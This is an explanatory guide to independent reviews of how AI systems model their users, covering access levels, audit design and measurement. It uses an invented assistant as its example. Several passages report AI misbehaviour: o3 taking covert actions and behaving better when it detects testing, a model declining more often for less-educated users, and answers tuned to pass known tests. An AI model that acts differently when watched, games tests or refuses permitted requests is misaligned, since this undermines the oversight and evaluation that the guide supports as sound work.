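# Independent reviews of how AI systems model people: access, staffing and reporting

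## What these reviews examine and what access means

Many AI systems learn about people. A chat assistant picks up hints about who is typing, a video service predicts what a viewer will watch next, and a company that trains an assistant often builds a second system to predict which answers people will prefer. In an independent review, reviewers who do not work for the system's developer examine what the system has learned about people and how that affects them.

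### Human models, user models and world models

An AI system's human model is what it has learned about people's traits, beliefs, wants and likely behaviour. Most of this is general. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, learns to predict how a text will continue. People wrote most of the text it learns from, so it picks up that someone who asks for a sick note probably feels unwell and that eight-year-olds have not studied calculus. The user model is the part of the human model about the person using the system. *Language Models Model Us*, a blog post on what models can infer from a person's writing, describes how a model starts a conversation with only what it has learned about users in general and learns more about the current user from each message.

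That starting point isn't necessarily neutral. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the internal user representations of three open language models over a large set of conversations. The average was a middle-income European man, apolitical and emotionally neutral, with harmless intentions. Only the harmless intentions had high confidence, and the choice of conversations probably shaped the other traits.

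A world model is what a system has learned about how its surroundings, other than people, are arranged and change. This includes the fact that bleach and acid together give off chlorine gas, and the layout of a warehouse that a robot has to cross. The field uses the term more loosely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, mention "world models" as internal models that may shape a language model's output, and use "user model" for a chat model's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

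Errors in a system's world model are easier to review than errors in its beliefs about people, because facts such as the chemistry of bleach are the same whoever asks, and anyone can look them up. "Belief" here means an estimate that a system forms and can act on, and does not imply that the system is conscious. Holmov and colleagues define it formally. For a trait *a* with a fixed set of values, and a conversation *c*, the belief *b*ₐ(*c*) is the probability that the model assigns to each value after processing the conversation. For income, that might be 0.2 for low, 0.7 for middle and 0.1 for high (made-up figures). Such a belief can cause problems in several ways.

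ChatGPT estimates whether its users are children, and the estimate can be wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that looks at signals such as the age of the account, the usual hours of use and the user's stated age. ChatGPT restricts sensitive content if the account seems to belong to someone under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the system at times mistook roughly 12 percent of minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and objected to sending a selfie or an identity document to get out of it. OpenAI prefers to mistake adults for minors rather than the reverse, so ChatGPT defaults to the more restricted version when the estimate is uncertain. The system can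 still place an account among the teenagers after the user gives an adult date of birth, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

A system's belief about a person can also be accurate but unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and had the users rate 215 of them. Users found 22 inaccurate and uncomfortable, including one in which the tool had mistaken a detail in a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the applicant. Another 15 were accurate but still uncomfortable, including one that touched on a participant's gender identity and legal records. Most of the conclusions caused little discomfort, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5, so a reviewer should not presume that every inference is an intrusion. The sample was small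 and used to chatbots. Because the conclusions came from the researchers' tool, the study shows how people react to what a system could infer but does not establish what ChatGPT itself had inferred.

Finally, a model's belief about a user can change its advice. Chen and colleagues asked a chat model about transport to Hawaii, and its answer included both direct and connecting flights. After they altered the model's internal representation of the user to indicate low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights, which was false and would help no traveller. Holmov and colleagues illustrate a milder case, in which a lower inferred income shifts travel suggestions towards cheaper options that many travellers would welcome.

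### The systems under review

Assistants that infer things about their users are the most familiar case. The user model may be separate from the language model that writes the answers. ChatGPT's age estimate comes from a separate model, and other assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory (the facts a system extracts from what a user has said) from inference (the conclusions it draws beyond those facts). For example, a request for help with an email about sick leave contains a few facts, but a system may also infer the user's job, health and relationship with their manager.

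A reward model is trained to score an assistant's answers as people would. To build one, a developer shows human raters two or more answers to the same question, records which they choose, and trains a model on these records, called preference data. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. A reward model therefore contains a picture of people, though often of the raters rather than the assistant's users. Mistakes in that picture can affect the assistant's answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, suggest that raters who know little about a topic favour answers that confirm what they already think, and that training on their choices may make assistants less accurate for less educated users. They offer this as a possible cause and did not test it.

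Simulators and recommenders predict behaviour. A recommender estimates what a shopper will click on. A simulator imitates people, as when a firm has a language model fill in a questionnaire as a thousand imaginary customers. Accuracy matters more directly here because the prediction is the product, and a bad one can hurt people who have never used the system, such as the real customers whose views the imaginary ones replaced. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models exaggerated and caricatured the people they simulated. The distinction between these systems and assistants is becoming less clear, since developers now want "proactive" assistants that predict a user's next action from past conversations and activity.

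### Four claims that a review may test

People who argue about whether an AI system "profiles" its users are often arguing about different things. Four claims need separating:

1. The belief claim: the system holds a belief about a person.
2. The accuracy claim: the belief is true of that person.
3. The behaviour claim: the belief changes what the system does.
4. The harm claim: the change leaves someone worse off.

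Evidence for one of these is rarely enough for another, and they call for different kinds of access.

If a reviewer can work out from a conversation that the user left school early, the information is in the conversation. That doesn't show that the system has formed its own estimate, as the belief claim requires. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that wording alone largely explains the published scores that seemed to show such estimates. This finding neither establishes that a system has a user model nor rules it out.

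Testing the accuracy claim requires comparing the system's belief about a user with facts about the real person. This claim can fail while the behaviour claim holds, because a mistaken belief can influence an answer just as a correct one can. A reviewer who wants to explain the system's behaviour therefore has to find out what that belief is, even if it is wrong.

To support the behaviour claim, a reviewer has to show that the system answered users differently because of what it believed about them. Different answers are not enough, because the users may have worded their questions differently, and a model can misread a badly spelled question without forming any view of the person who wrote it. The system's own account of its reasoning may not help. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave recent models the same tasks under different user identities and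 found small shifts in behaviour, which the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning. For example, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average when the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI than when the user appeared to be an ordinary user.

Zhong and colleagues add that these shifts were not obviously harmful in the situations they tested. A good explanation of gravity for a child differs from a good one for a physics graduate. *SHAPE* (2026), on language models as tutors, goes further and argues that a safe answer must adapt to what the student has mastered, even when two students ask the same question. On that view, giving both students the same answer can be a failure, if one needed a hint and the tutor gave a finished solution. A difference in outputs is therefore a reason to look for harm, but to claim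 harm the reviewer still has to say who is worse off and how.

Passing a belief on to others is also part of what a system "does". In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated how comfortable they were with different parties using the same inference. The average rating out of 5 was 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf.

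### Weights, activations and kinds of access

Language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored factors, adds the products and a stored constant, and applies a fixed function: *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The stored numbers, *w* and *b*, are called weights. They are set during training and, in ordinary use, are the same for every user.

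Activations, *a*, are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. The chat model that Chen and colleagues studied has about 13 billion weights, and at each layer they read 5,120 activations from a single position in the text. What a network has learned about people in general is in its weights, while an estimate about the current user forms in the activations during the conversation, unless the developer keeps it somewhere else, such as in saved notes. Deleting a saved note may achieve little, because the network can draw the same conclusion again from the next conversation.

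With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone with an account on a chat assistant has roughly this level of access.

White-box access means that the reviewer can also read or change the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) in white-box access. The paper uses "grey-box" for the many arrangements in between, such as letting a reviewer see some activations, or the probabilities behind each next word, but nothing more.

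Training-data access lets the reviewer inspect the data the system learned from, including human ratings. White-box access does not provide this, because the weights are derived from the data but do not list it. Casper and colleagues group training data with code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results under "outside-the-box" access. These other items are better treated separately, as development records, because a developer may well share its documents but withhold its data.

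### An invented example

Tansy is an invented chat assistant, as are all the figures about it. Two million people a month ask it household questions, such as how to clear a drain, how much of a medicine a child may take, and which cleaning products are safe to use together. Tansy never asks about schooling. Its developer has published this statement: "Users whom Tansy takes to be less educated get the same safety warnings as everyone else." The developer supports this with an internal test of 300 questions. Tansy received each question twice, once from a user who mentioned a university degree and once from a user who mentioned leaving school at 15. Warnings appeared in 93 percent of answers to the first group and 92 percent of answers to the second. An independent team will now check the statement.

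Suppose two people ask Tansy whether they can pour bleach into a toilet that still has limescale remover in it. One writes in neat paragraphs and mentions a dissertation, while the other writes two short lines with several spelling mistakes. Limescale removers are often acidic, so both people need a warning about chlorine gas. The answer to the second person may reasonably be shorter and use plainer words, but Tansy has failed that user if it leaves out the warning.

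Earlier research makes such a failure plausible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions with and without a short user biography before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described a less educated user. The gap was smaller on school science questions, and for GPT-4 it was not statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. Newer models have long since replaced these three, some of the biographies were close to caricature, and the study did not measure missing safety warnings. It is a reason to check Tansy, but it can't be used to estimate what the check will find.

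The developer's statement denies the behaviour claim only for warnings. It covers the people Tansy *takes* to be less educated, who may include a professor who types carelessly but not someone who left school at 15 and writes well. "The same safety warnings" could mean the same wording, the same frequency or the same protection. The statement might even be true while less educated people get fewer warnings. For example, Tansy could drop warnings whenever a question is short and misspelled, without forming any belief about the writer's schooling. The person with the limescale remover would be in just as much danger.

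## Agreeing the questions and the access

It makes more sense for Tansy's reviewers to start from the claim in dispute and ask for the least access that can settle it than to ask for everything the developer holds, including the weights, the training data and every internal test. The developer would probably refuse the larger request, and much of the material would have no bearing on safety warnings. A small request is also easier to defend, because the reviewers can explain why less access would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI systems that covertly work against their developers, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

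### From claims to requests

A review of a human model needs most of its access for three methods: paired tests, probes and steering. In a paired test, the reviewer sends two inputs that differ only in a cue about the person, and compares the outputs. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a user's age group, from activations. Its score means little unless it beats the text baseline, which is how well the wording alone predicts the same property. In steering, the reviewer changes activations but keeps the prompt fixed, to see whether behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues got the false answer about flights to Hawaii while steering.

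| Claim | Least access that can settle it | What a positive result would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the system holds a belief about a person | White-box access to read activations for inputs the reviewer sends. If the estimate sits in saved notes or a separate model, access to that instead | The system has formed an estimate of the trait, beyond what the wording gives away | Whether the estimate is true, and whether it affects any answer |
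| Accuracy: the belief is true of that person | The same access, plus reliable facts about people who have agreed to take part. Black-box access is enough if the product reveals its estimate | How often the system is right about those people | Whether it does as well with other kinds of people |
| Behaviour: the belief changes what the system does | Black-box access for paired tests, then white-box access to change activations | Paired test: a cue about the person changes the answer. Steering: changing the belief changes the answer | Whether anyone is worse off. After a paired test alone, also whether a belief was involved |
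| Harm: the change leaves someone worse off | Black-box access, an expert to judge the answers, and development records on who uses the product and for what | Some users get answers that put them at a disadvantage or in danger | What causes the difference, and how many people it has already hurt |

Reviewers sometimes try to settle the belief claim with black-box access, by asking the system to guess. If Tansy correctly guesses that a user left school at 15, it can draw that conclusion on request, but it may not do so when the same person asks about bleach. The request for white-box access can be modest, though. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists several techniques, including steering, that need information from individual layers of a network rather than the whole network.

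Testing the accuracy claim can require less access than testing the belief claim when a product acts openly on its estimate. An adult who is placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT learns what the system concluded about their age without seeing the model's activations. A reviewer could recruit volunteers of known age and count the mistakes.

For the behaviour claim, a negative result from a paired test is informative by itself. If Tansy gives the same warnings whatever the user says about schooling, and those cues did change Tansy's belief, then that belief isn't changing the warnings. A passing mention of a dissertation may not have changed the belief, and the reviewer needs to read some activations to find out.

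A reviewer can check the four claims without access to training data, except when the system is a reward model. The claims concern what a system represents and does now, while training data helps explain how it came to be that way. A reviewer should ask for the data when the job includes tracing a flaw to its source. To check how a reward model represents the raters, the reviewer needs a record of their choices, preferably ones the developer kept out of training.

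### How far black-box access goes

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are not rigorous enough on their own. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses influence the result. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining the parts of a product separately. If a Tansy answer contains a warning, the language model may have written it, or a filter may have added it afterwards. If the filter added it, the model could be dropping warnings for some users, and nobody would notice until the developer changed the filter.

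Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it tests the system as it behaves. An auditor who sends a question and gets a dangerous answer can attribute that answer to the system with certainty, whereas people can dispute how code or data affects the system's behaviour. Black-box tests also keep trade secrets private, cost less than the alternatives and can run before a product is released. The same test still works after the developer retrains the model, which helps anyone who wants to repeat a review every year.

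The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. It can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they recommend adding other information where those things matter. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but object to relying on them alone. The papers differ on how much to add. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit method that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each. That is a good argument for a regulator with hundreds of products to check, but it has less force for a team that is reviewing one assistant and has time to learn how it works.

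Queries also may not show how a system normally behaves, because some recent models can tell when someone is testing them and behave better when they notice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which the model o3 took covert actions 13.2 percent of the time, and 24.2 percent once researchers had removed its reasoning about being in a test. That work concerned deception, and household advice may not change as much. But a question about drain cleaner that opens with a stilted biography looks like a test, so Tansy's reviewers have a reason to write prompts that resemble real ones.

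Cen and Alur also propose treating a review as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence it needs. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Once the parties agree on the presumption and an acceptable error rate, they can use statistics to work out how much evidence is required.

Tansy's internal test shows how this can change an access request. Of its 300 questions, 279 produced a warning for the graduate and 276 for the user who left school at 15, a gap of three questions or 1 percentage point. For the second user, Tansy may have dropped the warning from three answers and left it unchanged in the rest, or dropped it from 15 and added it to 12. With *b* warnings lost, *c* gained and *n* questions, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. For 15 lost and 12 gained, that is about 1.7 points,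 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −2.4 to 4.4 points. This result would not overturn a presumption that Tansy treats both users alike, but it would also not be enough if the developer had to prove that the gap is under 2 points. The reviewers need the results for each question because the two published percentages don't show which pattern occurred.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

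The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe access to the model itself, but a review can also fail for lack of documents or time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three aspects of access. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information covers training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. The evaluation time frame is how long the evaluator has. Plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. A reviewer with the entire training set but no activations will still struggle to find a hidden bias in how a model represents people, and a reviewer with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

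The authors combine these aspects into three access levels:

- AL1 offers black-box access and minimal information. It is broader than it sounds, since it includes the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training and the option of switching off filters.
- AL2 adds the probabilities behind each next word, further training on the evaluator's own data, and descriptions of the developer's test methods.
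- AL3 adds full access to activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports.

A reviewer of human models should be careful with these labels. The paper's general description of grey-box access includes some activations, but its list for AL2 has none, so a team that agrees to AL2 may be unable to run a probe. Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put the simpler kind under grey-box. It is safer for the agreement to list the operations themselves, such as "read activations at every layer for up to 20,000 inputs", than to rely on a label. The scheme was also designed for evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. Its training-data items at the lower levels cover excluded websites and hazardous topics, so a reviewer who wants preference data or the raters' instructions will have to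 add them.

Access levels describe what reviewers can examine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and in particular how much those conclusions rely on the company's own claims. They had in mind audits of whole frontier companies, those with the most capable general-purpose systems. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

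| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence, favourable test results picked out from worse ones | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, long-running concealment |
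| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large training runs the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

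A review of one statement about one assistant is far smaller than any of this and should cost far less, but the habit of asking which claims depend on trusting the developer is still worth copying. Suppose Tansy's developer gives the team a special connection for testing and says it runs the same model as the public product. Auditors at AAL-1 would largely accept that. At AAL-2 they would check it, which the team can do easily by sending some of the same questions through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers.

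### Developers' objections and the safeguards on offer

Developers have reason to be cautious about granting access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as high, medium or low, where "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access.

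| Type of access | Risks rated high | Some risks rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Bypassing safety controls | Theft of the model (medium), accidental exposure (low) |
| Reading model internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Bypassing safety controls (medium) |
| Changing model internals | Tampering with the model, bypassing safety controls, use of the model to cause harm, access that outlasts the review | Theft of the model (medium) |
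| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities by a rival, accidental exposure | Tampering with the model (medium) |

Every type of access carries some risk, and the power to change a model's internals carries the most. That doesn't necessarily rule out steering, because the RUSI category combines temporary changes to activations with permanent changes to weights and the removal of safety controls. Steering changes activations for one answer and leaves the stored model as it was. Reviewers should ask for it separately and explain that the change is temporary, or the developer may refuse them as it would refuse someone who wanted to retrain the model.

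The ratings are best read as a starting point for negotiation. They come from published research, reported incidents and consultation with experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix also deals with closed frontier models. Its rows omit real users' conversations, which may be the most sensitive material in a review of how AI systems model people.

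Of the objections to access, the risk of stolen weights has the best technical answer. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the model. They say this allows every white-box technique they list except copying. Reviewers send their code to the developer's computers and receive only the results. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size from the probabilities it returned, so a developer may reasonably limit which results it sends back. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that protect both the model and the auditor's tests, could help further. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

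Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because a reviewer can't forget what a document said. Evaluators often work for several competing companies. The usual remedies, which come from law and accounting, are confidentiality agreements, reading rooms on company premises, and "clean teams", in which the few people who see the most sensitive material take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. Developers can also black out details irrelevant to the question. In Tansy's case, the reviewers need to know how the developer decided that an answer contained a warning, but not what it paid for its computers.

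The developer has no right to waive its users' privacy. People who told Tansy about their medicines and their children did not agree to share this with a review team. Reviewers can avoid most of the problem by inventing users or recruiting volunteers. If they also want to know how often real people send short, misspelled questions about chemicals, the developer can run the team's code itself and return only totals. Hurel and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person.

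Another objection is that this takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison at the company and standard terms that the parties don't have to renegotiate each time. They conclude that frontier companies could provide AL2 today with existing safeguards.

### What the law requires and what reviewers get

Companies that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators of their most capable models enough access, information, time and resources. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues read this as requiring at least AL1. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which Charnock and colleagues take to include those for harmful manipulation, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

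The Code could therefore support a review of whether a model uses what it infers about people to manipulate them. A failure to warn less educated users about chlorine gas would be much harder to classify as manipulation. The Code applies to models, so if Tansy's developer built the assistant on another company's model, these commitments would be the other company's.

Recommenders can face stricter rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have a yearly independent audit, and Cen and Alur put the maximum fine for failing to comply at 6 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Tlaie and Farrell, the auditors' access extends to source code and all relevant data. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after. Neither law would help someone who wanted to examine a chat assistant that answers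 household questions. That reviewer depends mostly on what the developer will agree to.

Until recently, outside evaluators were given little time or access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could find no case of outside evaluators having white-box access to a closed model, and no company that appeared to have allowed them more than 20 business days.

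The situation began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The case for embedding evaluators is that problems can start long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version miss risks from a company's internal use of its models, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

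On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on these terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They do not get customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. This is a considerable advance, since Tlaie and Farrell had described on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible only the year before. But without customer data, even an embedded team could not check what Claude concludes about its actual users, so a review of how Claude models people would have to work with volunteers.

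OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling a different commitment, the September White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. The OpenAI and Anthropic programmes address catastrophic risks at two of the largest developers, so a reviewer of a smaller product can cite them as a precedent but has no right to the same access.

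### Terms to fix in writing

Where the law gives no right of access, a reviewer can rely only on the written agreement. Tansy's team and the developer agree on the following points before testing begins. The figures are invented.

- **Model version.** The agreement names the exact version, along with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and its settings for saved notes. The developer keeps this version available until the review ends, even if it updates the public product. Otherwise the team could spend a month testing something that no longer exists.
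- **Safeguards on or off.** The team tests with Tansy's filters on, to see what users receive, and with them off, to see what the language model does by itself. The report will say which results came from which setting.
- **Rate limits.** The team plans to send 500 questions in two versions each, and to repeat every one ten times because Tansy's answers vary. That makes 10,000 requests. At the 500 a day that an ordinary account allows, the requests alone would take 20 days, so the developer raises the limit to 5,000.
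- **Duration.** The team has 30 business days, counted from the day the connection works. Its passwords expire automatically at the end.
- **Logs.** Hurel and colleagues want developers to log and review evaluators' sessions for security, while Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from watching the tests, in case they adjust the product to pass. Tansy's developer records when the team connects and how much it sends. An outside party holds the contents, and opens them only if there is a suspected breach.
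- **Support staff.** One engineer answers questions within two working days. The developer also promises in writing that no employee will suffer for answering the team's questions. Such a promise may matter: Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes two people who believe that OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

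The agreement also says when access will widen. From the start, the team can read activations for its own test questions, because it needs to know whether its cues change how Tansy models the user. If warnings are at least 3 points rarer for one group, the developer will permit steering. If the team then needs to trace the cause, it can examine the preference data on the developer's premises. The developer accepts these steps in advance because it would have good reason to resist them after a bad result.

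Finally, the parties agree that if the developer refuses something it has promised, an independent mediator will decide the dispute within a week. Brundage and colleagues would go further if a company refused access without adequate justification, and have the auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. That may be too strong for a small review, since a refusal can have innocent causes, such as a contract with a supplier. Tansy's team settles for the right to name each refusal in its report, next to the claim the team could not test as a result.

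## Who should be on the review team

Tansy's reviewers now have 30 business days, 10,000 requests and permission to read activations. A team of good engineers could use all of this and still get the wrong answer. To test the developer's statement, the team has to decide who counts as "less educated" and what counts as "the same safety warnings", find people who fit the first definition, and show that a difference in the answers comes from schooling and not from the phrasing of a question. Behavioural scientists, such as psychologists and sociologists, are trained for this work, but most engineers are not.

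### Turning a claim into something measurable

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made an early case for hiring social scientists in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers who want AI systems to learn human values have to ask people questions, and the way a question is put changes how people's biases affect their answers. Irving and Askell thought that a background in machine learning was not enough to run experiments on this, and called for people from fields such as experimental psychology, economics and political science. In a companion post of the same name, they announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists. They were writing about training future systems rather than reviewing existing products, but a reviewer who studies a reward model faces the same difficulty with preference data.

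Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to evaluation. They point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring abstract and disputed concepts, such as ideology and democracy, and they adapt a four-level method from that work. Applied to Tansy, the levels are:

1. **Background concept:** everything that people might mean by "the same safety warnings".
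2. **Systematised concept:** one explicit definition. For example, an answer contains a warning if it names the danger and the action that causes it, before any instruction that could lead to it.
3. **Measurement instruments:** the grading guide, and the people or software that apply it.
4. **Measurements:** the resulting scores.

Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Suppose Tansy's developer counted any answer containing "careful" or "danger" as a warning. "Be careful, some cleaners are strong" would count, although it doesn't tell anyone to keep bleach away from limescale remover. If the definition is written down, a toxicologist or a user can object to it without reading any code.

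The team then has to check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it claims to measure. Experts can look for anything important that the trait's definition leaves out. The team can also check that the scores agree with those from another sound method and don't simply follow something unrelated. For example, if Tansy's warning score rises and falls with the length of the answer, the team may be measuring length.

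Published tests of language models often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. Screening with a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
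|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Even among the papers with a definition, 47.8 percent defined a concept whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the counts don't show how good the tests of how AI systems model people are. But the reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing, so the results are hard to dismiss as a complaint from another discipline.

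A behavioural scientist would also question the cues in Tansy's internal test. In England the school-leaving age rose from 15 to 16 in 1972, so a user who mentions leaving school at 15 is probably at least in their late sixties. If Tansy answers that person differently, it may be responding to age rather than schooling. The scientist could fix this by writing several versions of each cue, such as "I left school without any exams", and adding a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I live near the station". If warnings vary as much between two descriptions of the same schooling as they do between the graduate and the early leaver, the wording is a more likely explanation than schooling.

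### A human test that misleads

One shortcut is to give the AI system a questionnaire that psychologists have already validated on people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The sexism test asks how strongly the respondent agrees with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men."

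The models' answers became much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which should make little difference to people. The tests had seemed to work at first, because the models answered fairly consistently when the researchers rephrased the items, and scores on different tests were related in the ways psychologists would expect.

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. None of the tests predicted what the models did. For sexism and racism, the expected relationship was reversed. Models with lower sexism scores, for example, tended to write letters with more gender stereotypes. A reviewer who relied on the questionnaire could have recommended the worst model for writing reference letters.

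A questionnaire designed for people may contain the wrong questions for a model. "Personality" may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, a problem that *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls construct equivalence. Psychologists often sort human personality into five broad factors, but *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers to a standard questionnaire did not fall into the same five.

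Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models described themselves consistently. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' answers, the average correlation between those ratings and the self-descriptions was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Contreras suggests that training may shape how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match. The study is a preprint, and 25 models is a small sample.

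Some of the evidence is positive. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a detailed questionnaire can predict a model's behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, if the questions and the task come in the same session. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the link disappeared when the questions and the task came in separate sessions. People's questionnaire answers can also be poor predictors of their behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research that found a correlation of roughly 0 to 0.20 between the two.

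Reviewers could ask Tansy whether it treats less educated users differently, but on this evidence they should not count its answer for or against the developer.

### Studies with human participants

A paired test can show that Tansy drops a warning, but not whether anyone would then mix the chemicals. Supporting a claim of harm sometimes requires a study of people. Two recent studies of AI influence show what such a study involves, although neither was designed to find out how a model represents its users.

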